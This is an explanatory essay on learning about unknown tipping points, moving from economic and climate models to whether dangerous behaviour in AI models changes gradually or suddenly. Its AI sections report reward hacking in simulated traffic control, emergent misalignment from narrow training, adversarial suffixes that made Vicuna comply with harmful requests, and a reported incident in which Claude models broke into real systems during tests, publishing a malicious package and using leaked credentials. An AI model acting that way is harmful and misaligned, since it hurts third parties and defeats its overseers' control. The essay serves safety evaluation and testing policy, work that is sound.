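Rob (1991), in *Learning and Capacity Expansion under Demand Uncertainty*, found this kind of gradual approach among firms entering a new market of unknown size. Any capacity beyond what the market can absorb is wasted, so firms enter in waves that get smaller. An earlier version, *Learning and Capacity Expansion in a New Market Under Uncertainty* (1988), shows that if every market size up to some maximum is equally likely, each wave fills a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to that maximum. For example, if the maximum is 100, a unit of capacity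 costs five periods' revenue and firms discount the future by 10% per period, the first three waves are 9.1, 8.3 and 7.5. Firms enter more slowly than would be best for society because early entrants aren't paid for the information they give to later ones.

In an extreme case, the best approach is to take tiny steps very quickly. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) models a manager who draws on a reserve that also rises and falls by chance. The manager risks crossing the threshold, and learns about it, only when the reserve reaches a new low. What remains after a crossing still has some value. Sometimes the manager would like to extract a large amount at once, but only if doing so didn't cross the threshold. The closest alternative is to extract it continuously at great speed, which lets the manager detect any crossing without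 overshooting. There is no ideal speed, because a faster one is always slightly better.

A warning sign before the threshold can reduce the risk of crossing it. Suppose a sign, such as the slower recovery that precedes some tipping points, always appears whenever the learner is within 5 units of the threshold. A learner that sees no warning at 50 then knows that 55 is safe. It can continue in steps of 5, checking after each one, until the warning appears. A step of 10 from 50 would have an 11% risk of crossing the threshold.

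Johari and Schmit consider a weaker kind of signal, where a subscriber who gets too many emails may ignore one instead of leaving. The company's best policy is then to search step by step, sending more emails after a success and fewer after one is ignored. But the policy stops searching early. When annoyed subscribers had an even chance of staying, it never came close to the limit of a subscriber who would have tolerated 90% of the maximum. A learner can use this kind of signal only if it can survive crossing the threshold some of the time.

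Learners also take small steps when they can't move any faster. If Diekert's single user starts from 0 and can add at most 10 units per period, the best plan goes to 10, 20, 30 and finally 34.6. Without the limit, the user would go straight to 35.1. The limited plan stops slightly lower because the user has more to lose by the time of the final step. The user would still prefer to move all at once.

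In *Watch Your Step* (2014), Lemoine and Traeger model a planner who learns about a climate threshold by observing how the climate responds in each period. Diekert attributes the gradual approach in their model partly to the time it takes to build up capital and partly to damage that grows with the overshoot. In an earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), the threshold is equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest reached so far and 4.27°C of warming, so the next tenth of a degree has a 3% chance of crossing it at 1°C of warming and an 8% chance at 3°C.

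The planner may also be unable to stop at the last safe level. If temperature responded immediately to carbon dioxide, the best policy in the 2012 model would hold temperature at the highest level known to be safe, and keep it there for most of a century. With a realistic delay, temperature peaks only after the carbon dioxide concentration starts to fall. The results depend on the assumed range of thresholds, which Lemoine and Traeger describe as necessarily a guess. With an upper limit of 3°C and a severe tipping point, warming peaks just above 2.5°C. As they raise the limit towards 9°C, the best policy approaches the one for a world without a threshold, where warming peaks at 3.3°C.

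### Crossings that take time to show

All these models assume that disaster follows a crossing immediately or by the next period. But warming might already have committed the Greenland ice sheet to rapid melting that won't become visible for decades. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a planner who triggers a disaster by crossing an unknown threshold. The disaster strikes after a random delay, and the planner sees the disaster but not the crossing.

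Liski and Salanié define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that past actions have already triggered a disaster, given that none has happened yet. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the planner has just crossed the threshold, and the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of ten years. Out of 100 such planners, 20 have crossed. After ten years, disaster has struck about 12.6 of them, while 7.4 are still waiting for it and 80 were never in danger. The legacy for those who have seen no disaster is 7.4 out of 87.4, or about 8%. In general, after t quiet years it is

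π₀e^(−t/τ) / (π₀e^(−t/τ) + 1 − π₀),

where π₀ is the initial legacy and τ is the average delay. After 20 quiet years it is about 3%.

The timing of past steps now matters. In the earlier example, a planner who has just moved from 50 to 60 has a legacy of 20%. If the planner moved to 55 ten years ago and to 60 today, the legacy is 15%. Going slowly hasn't made a crossing less likely, but any disaster triggered by the first step has had ten years to appear.

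The delay connects two older kinds of model. In a hazard-rate model, each level carries some chance of disaster per year, even if the planner stays at that level. At 2% a year, the chance of avoiding disaster for a century is 13%. In an unknown-threshold model, a level that has proved safe stays safe, so a planner can avoid all risk by remaining there. SafeOpt also treats a safe action as one that stays safe.

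Diekert objects that hazard-rate models make disaster inevitable in the long run, even if people stop using the resource altogether. Liski and Salanié reply that unknown-threshold models have the opposite fault, because their planners can be certain that they have done no harm so far. In Liski and Salanié's terms, a hazard-rate model sets the legacy at 1 and an unknown-threshold model sets it at 0. The match with hazard-rate models is inexact, since many of them let the planner postpone disaster by retreating, while in Liski and Salanié's model retreating can only make the disaster less damaging.

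### Bolder or more cautious

A planner with a large legacy might reason that disaster is probably coming anyway and enjoy the benefits while they last, or might retreat to limit the damage. The choice depends on the expected harm from going one unit further, which, apart from a discount for the delay, is

(1 − π)hD + πD′.

Here π is the legacy, h is the chance that the extra unit crosses the threshold if the planner hasn't already crossed it, D is the damage from a disaster at the present level, and D′ is how much that damage grows with each unit.

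Suppose h is 2% and D is 100. With no legacy, the expected harm is 2. A legacy of 50% reduces it to 1.25 if D′ is 0.5, which makes the planner bolder, but raises it to 3.5 if D′ is 5, which makes the planner more cautious.

Liski and Salanié prove that the policy depends on which of two levels is higher. The first is where the planner would stop if sure that no disaster was coming, and the second is where the planner would aim if sure that one was. In their pandemic example, too many infections could make the health system collapse. When the planner prioritizes the economy, the two levels are 50 and 110 infections. Infections rise from 32 to somewhere between them, and they rise further if the legacy is larger. In a similar model of carbon emissions, a planner whose legacy is above a critical value never stops emitting and is certain to trigger the disaster.

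Such fatalism can be rational for a planner who weighs disaster against income, but it would be dangerous in a learner that must never cause a catastrophe. A learner that overestimated its legacy could trigger a disaster it wrongly thought was already coming. Liski and Salanié suggest that belief in a high legacy may explain why Sweden's early Covid-19 policy was more lenient than Finland's or Norway's. The evidence for this is thin. Sweden's state epidemiologist argued that nobody could contain the virus, which is different from believing that the country had already crossed a threshold.

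When damage grows steeply with the level, the planner starts by lowering it. In another version of the pandemic, infections start at 230 and the planner imposes a complete lockdown if there is any legacy. As time passes without a collapse, the legacy shrinks and the planner gradually lets infections return to 230. A larger legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the final level of infections. If the previous peak was below the level at which a planner with no legacy would stop, the planner later resumes experimenting and goes beyond that peak.

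Two planners at the same level, with the same preferences, may also act differently because they got there at different times. In the model of carbon emissions, suppose each extra unit brings a benefit of 1 and would add 8, after discounting, to the damage from any disaster already on its way. A planner who has passed the level at which one with no legacy would stop should retreat if the legacy is above one eighth, or 12.5%. A planner with a legacy of 20% therefore retreats, while one who made the same move ten years ago and has seen no disaster since has a legacy of 8% and stays put.

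Diekert argues that users still experiment at once or never when disaster is delayed. This is compatible with Liski and Salanié's result because users in Diekert's basic model can't reduce the harm after crossing the threshold, so they gain nothing by retreating while they wait to find out whether they have crossed it.

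## Does dangerous behaviour in AI models grow gradually or jump?

AI developers also approach thresholds whose position they don't know. They build each new language model with more computation or better methods than the last, test it for dangerous abilities and decide whether to release it. A test of one model is evidence about the next only if dangerous behaviour changes gradually between them. Whether it does depends partly on what is changing: the model's size, how strongly it is trained towards a goal, the situation it is in, or the number of times people use it.

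### Larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²² calculations got almost no arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers right, while those trained with more did far better than chance. Google's LaMDA models also improved suddenly, but only at about 10²³ calculations, so a developer who used the jump in one family of models to predict the jump in the other could have been wrong by a factor of five.

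Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates the jumps. An answer to an arithmetic problem usually counts as right only if every digit is right. When they instead scored GPT-3 by how far each answer was from the correct one, its performance improved gradually. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates the explanation that an all-or-nothing score can jump while the model's probability for each correct token (a word or part of a word) improves smoothly.

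For example, if a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and each step independently succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰. This chance rises steeply with p but doesn't jump. The slope is 10p⁹, which is 0.4 at an accuracy of 0.7 and 6.3 at 0.95, and never more than 10. When a harm requires every step to succeed, the all-or-nothing score is the right one and its steep rise is real. Schaeffer and colleagues contributed a precursor, the accuracy on each step. A tester who gives a model twenty complete tasks when its accuracy is 0.7 has a 56% chance of seeing no success at all. A tester who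 scores the 200 separate steps will see about 140 successes, and can calculate how a further improvement in accuracy would change the chance of completing the task.

The calculation fails if one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose a model does nine steps with an accuracy of 0.99 each and always fails the tenth. Its average accuracy is 0.89, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 32%, but the actual rate is zero. If the model then learns to do the tenth step as well as the others, the rate jumps to 90%.

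Models seem to learn some skills abruptly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct token, and still found that abilities rose sharply, both during training and from smaller models to larger ones. The paper traces this to attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier words to draw on. The researchers could bring out an ability before it arose naturally by altering a few of these heads. So a model may show no sign of an ability on an ordinary test even when a small change would give it that ability.

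A model's average error can fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill suddenly. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its average error, called the loss, falls smoothly as models and data sets grow. The same paper cites the hypothesis that a model learns thousands of skills suddenly, at different times, and that these small jumps add up to what looks like a smooth curve. The loss corresponds to the population's death rate in the poison example, and a dangerous skill corresponds to one person's lethal dose. If 10,000 skills contribute equally to the improvement, each accounts for 0.01 per cent of it.

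An overall score can also stay flat while performance on different kinds of questions changes. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty. Over a range of model sizes, performance fell on easy questions and rose on hard ones. If half the questions are easy and accuracy on them drops from 60% to 50% while accuracy on the hard ones rises from 20% to 30%, the overall score stays at 40%. The score then rises sharply once performance on the easy questions starts to improve again. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to predict where this will happen, so testers who split the results by difficulty may get a warning they would miss in the overall score.

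### A steady trend in task length

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" has grown fairly steadily. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that it doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jumps even though developers had greatly expanded their training. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. Epoch AI, another research group, found that progress on several measures sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. This was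 a faster rate of improvement rather than a jump, and it may be limited to fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

The time horizon is an average over many tasks, and success on a single task can change much faster. If a model has a constant chance of failing in each hour of work and its time horizon is H hours, it completes a 24-hour task with probability 2^(−24/H). That is 6% at a horizon of 6 hours, 25% at 12 and 50% at 24. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the model's successors would go from 6% to 50% in a little over seven months.

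Even forecasts of the average have quickly gone wrong. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within two months, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a new model released only two and a half months after the previous leader. But METR had few tasks that long, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean almost no progress and the upper end a thirteenfold increase, so it is unclear from this estimate whether progress had jumped.

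### Training that pushes too hard on a goal

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a number, the reward, which its designers hope reflects what they want. If the reward is slightly wrong, a more capable program may find ways to exploit the error. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings, and varied the programs' size, training time and other aspects of their capability. In some cases, as the programs became more capable, the reward kept rising but the outcome the designers wanted suddenly got much worse.

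A program that controlled cars near a motorway slip road was rewarded for the average speed of traffic instead of short journey times. Less capable versions let cars merge, but a more capable version blocked the slip road to keep the motorway moving fast. With ten cars, merging might give everyone a speed of 24 metres per second, while perfect blocking lets nine cars do 30 and stops the tenth, for an average of 27. A less skilled program that can average only 23 by blocking will let the cars merge. As its skill improves, the average it can reach by blocking rises smoothly, and the best strategy switches when that average passes 24. The reward hardly changes at the switch, but one car is now stuck on the slip road. Smoothly changing scores can therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour when a program picks the strategy with the highest score.

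Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found smooth curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. In the simplest method, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the imitation scores highest. The distance d from the model's original behaviour is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the true score, measured from its starting point, followed

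R = d(α − βd),

where α and β changed smoothly with the size of the imitation. The true score rises, levels off and then falls, while the imitation's score keeps rising.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, R peaks at 1 when the program picks the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 10,000 lowers R by only about a fifth from that peak. A developer could also forecast the peak, because R/d falls in a straight line as d grows, like the inverse of the multiplication in a reactor, and reaches zero at twice the value of d where R peaks. Measurements at the best of 6 answers and the best of 25, where R/d is 0.76 and 0.62, are enough to draw the line.

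The two results differ mainly because Gao and colleagues averaged over many answers from a model that was gradually moving away from its starting point, while Pan and colleagues compared programs that could adopt entirely different strategies. In both studies, a learner that saw only the faulty reward would get no warning. The forecast needs at least some measurements of the true score, which may be unavailable for the worst harms.

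### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it misbehave much more widely. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

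The evidence is mixed on whether misalignment caused by narrow training sets in suddenly. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues (2025) found a sharp transition when they trained a very small addition to a model and left the rest fixed. The addition acquired its harmful direction within a narrow window of training steps, in models of several families and sizes. *Phase Transitions* calls such transitions established, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) disputes this. Its experiments also produced misalignment through narrow training, with a single small addition and with many, but found no reproducible transition inside the model that consistently predicted when the misbehaviour would begin.

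*An Emergent Mirage* also found that an apparent jump can come from the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect depended on differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could misalign and realign models repeatedly. A developer therefore can't yet count on a sharp transition as a warning. The result doesn't refute the transition that Turner and colleagues saw, which may be easier to see when training can change a model in only one direction.

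People who can monitor a model's training may get some warning. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* predicts that the size of the training updates will peak some time before the behaviour changes. The paper states that its theory would be contradicted by evidence that the peak is the important transition itself rather than a precursor. It also cites Hennick and Corlouer (2026), who derived a measure of critical slowing down for certain transitions during training. These ideas need to be tested on large models before anyone could rely on them.

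### Small changes to the input

A finished model can also behave very differently in response to nearly identical inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a picture that an image classifier had labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they changed the picture's colour values by amounts too small to see, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

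Their explanation does not require a jump. A picture of 224 by 224 points in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose the classifier multiplies each value by a weight of about 0.01, positive or negative, and adds the results to get a score. Changing every value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, this multiplies the odds by about 36,000. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only 0.03.

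The score is therefore Lipschitz continuous, yet a change too small to see can push a picture across the boundary. Random noise would almost never do this, but an attacker who calculates the right direction can do it immediately. Safety against attackers depends on the worst input within their reach, and thousands of random tests reveal little about it.

Text changes by whole tokens, so a change to a prompt can't be arbitrarily small. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search for strings of odd characters to add to harmful requests. With these strings, the open chat model Vicuna complied with 99 out of 100 requests. The inputs look strange to a person, but detectors of unfamiliar inputs are unreliable, and an attacker can also search for inputs that fool the detector.

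### A simulated attack that became real

Sometimes the same behaviour becomes harmful because the surroundings are different. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The incidents covered seven test runs, each involving about 10 to 34 hours of work.

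In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The same commands would have hurt nobody inside a sealed test. A safety function based on the model's actions would therefore have changed little between the simulation and the real internet, even though the harm jumped. It would have been much better to measure whether the test machine could reach an outside address, which the testers could have checked before the model started.

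Anthropic also re-ran the models from points within the incidents, after editing the evidence they saw. When the edits made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. A tester who assumed that both models responded to doubt in the same way would have been wrong.

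Anthropic had some warning, because it had reported milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models. It regards the incidents as worse cases of the same problems. But its tests before release did not show how severe these problems could be, because none had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulated results carry over to real situations.

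The behaviour was therefore common in the right conditions, although it looked extremely rare overall. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as severe, so the overall rate was seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. A model can have a tiny average risk across situations even if it would fail most of the time in one of them.

### Many more uses

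Rare behaviour also becomes likely when people use a model often enough. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million requests, a test with 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of revealing it, while a billion requests would produce about 1,000 cases. The risk per request stays the same and the total risk rises smoothly with use, but if the test finds no cases, it shows only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence (the 3/n rule).

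In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure risk before the first failure by estimating the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so a tester can calculate the chance of a particular harmful text even if it is one in a billion and the text never appears. The researchers found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests. They used this pattern to forecast behaviour such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to a thousand times more requests than they had tested.

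The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest score in a sample rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the sample size. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻¹² and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁹. The exponent has shrunk from 12 to 9, and if the line is straight, it shrinks to three quarters of its previous size with every tenfold increase in the sample. A million requests is three more tenfold increases, so the riskiest would have an exponent of 9 × 0.75³, or 3.8, which is a probability of about one in 6,300.

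Small errors in the slope grow as the forecast extends further. If the exponent really shrinks to 0.7 of its size each time, the answer for a million requests is about one in 1,200, and if it shrinks to 0.8, about one in 41,000. The forecasts also cover at most a thousandfold increase, so 1,000 test requests can support a forecast for a million requests but not for a billion.

A less visible error arises if later requests differ from the tested ones. The line describes the extremes of one population of requests, and requests from attackers searching for weaknesses belong to a different one, as do tests with a misconfigured internet connection. Even an accurate forecast from ordinary cybersecurity exercises might have missed what Mythos 5 did, because those exercises didn't include the relevant situation.

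### Testing before the threshold

Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Tests have to show that a model is close to a threshold before it gets there. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests at least every three months and whenever effective computation (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It also called for a sixfold buffer in effective computation between a model that passed the tests and the threshold. If the threshold is at least six times away, a fourfold increase can't reach it. But nobody could establish the sixfold distance without assuming that abilities grow smoothly with computation.

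Anthropic removed the numerical buffer in October 2024 and lengthened the interval between tests to six months, because frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says that tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict one. It judged the risk minimal for the time being because "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but said it might need numerical predictions later. The argument is reasonable for abilities that improve in line with the average, but relying on it gives little protection against a single skill that appears suddenly.

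Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A jump would therefore trigger an extra analysis, but for an internal model it may appear a month after Anthropic has recognised the jump. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In the current policy, the firmest commitments to delay depend on what competitors do, because Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of development.

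A fixed interval also allows more change as progress speeds up. This table uses METR's task lengths.

| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days (long-run trend) | 1.35 times | 1.83 times |
| 185 days (2024) | 1.41 times | 1.98 times |
| 135 days (2025) | 1.60 times | 2.55 times |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.78 times | 3.17 times |

Progress may be speeding up partly because AI models now do some of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a six-month gap between tests covers what used to be a year's progress, and at the top of the interval it covers a year and a half's. Outsiders can't fully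 check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The uncertainty in a test result can exceed the progress models make before the next test. The range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest rate. METR has since introduced harder tasks, but a buffer still has to cover measurement error as well as growth between tests, just as SafeOpt subtracts measurement error from its margin.

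OpenAI's tests gave some warning in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met it. The warning came in time to strengthen safeguards before release, but too late to prevent dangers from training or internal use, because the model already existed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its framework and that new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs.

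One response is to check more often. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Some checks would then happen during a model's training rather than between models, so a sudden change would have less time to go unnoticed. OpenAI concedes that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

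Developers could also set limits on a quantity that does change smoothly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that they share a measure called perplexity, whose logarithm is the pretraining loss, and agree not to pass certain values until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a stated milestone. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. In natural logarithms, that corresponds to a model giving the correct token a typical probability of about 50%. But Pachocki doesn't know what those abilities will be and accepts that developers may not be testing for them. Developers could use the loss to estimate roughly when to expect something new, but they would still have to find out whether it was dangerous.

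In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that companies' scores aren't comparable, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. If two models each have a total loss of 1,000 on a passage, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference.

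Capabilities can also grow while the loss stays fixed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates from openly available reasoning models that capabilities at a fixed perplexity rise 52% as fast as at the frontier (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same of the leading companies' models, but if it is true of them, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. At half speed, METR's task lengths would double every seven months, close to the long-run trend.
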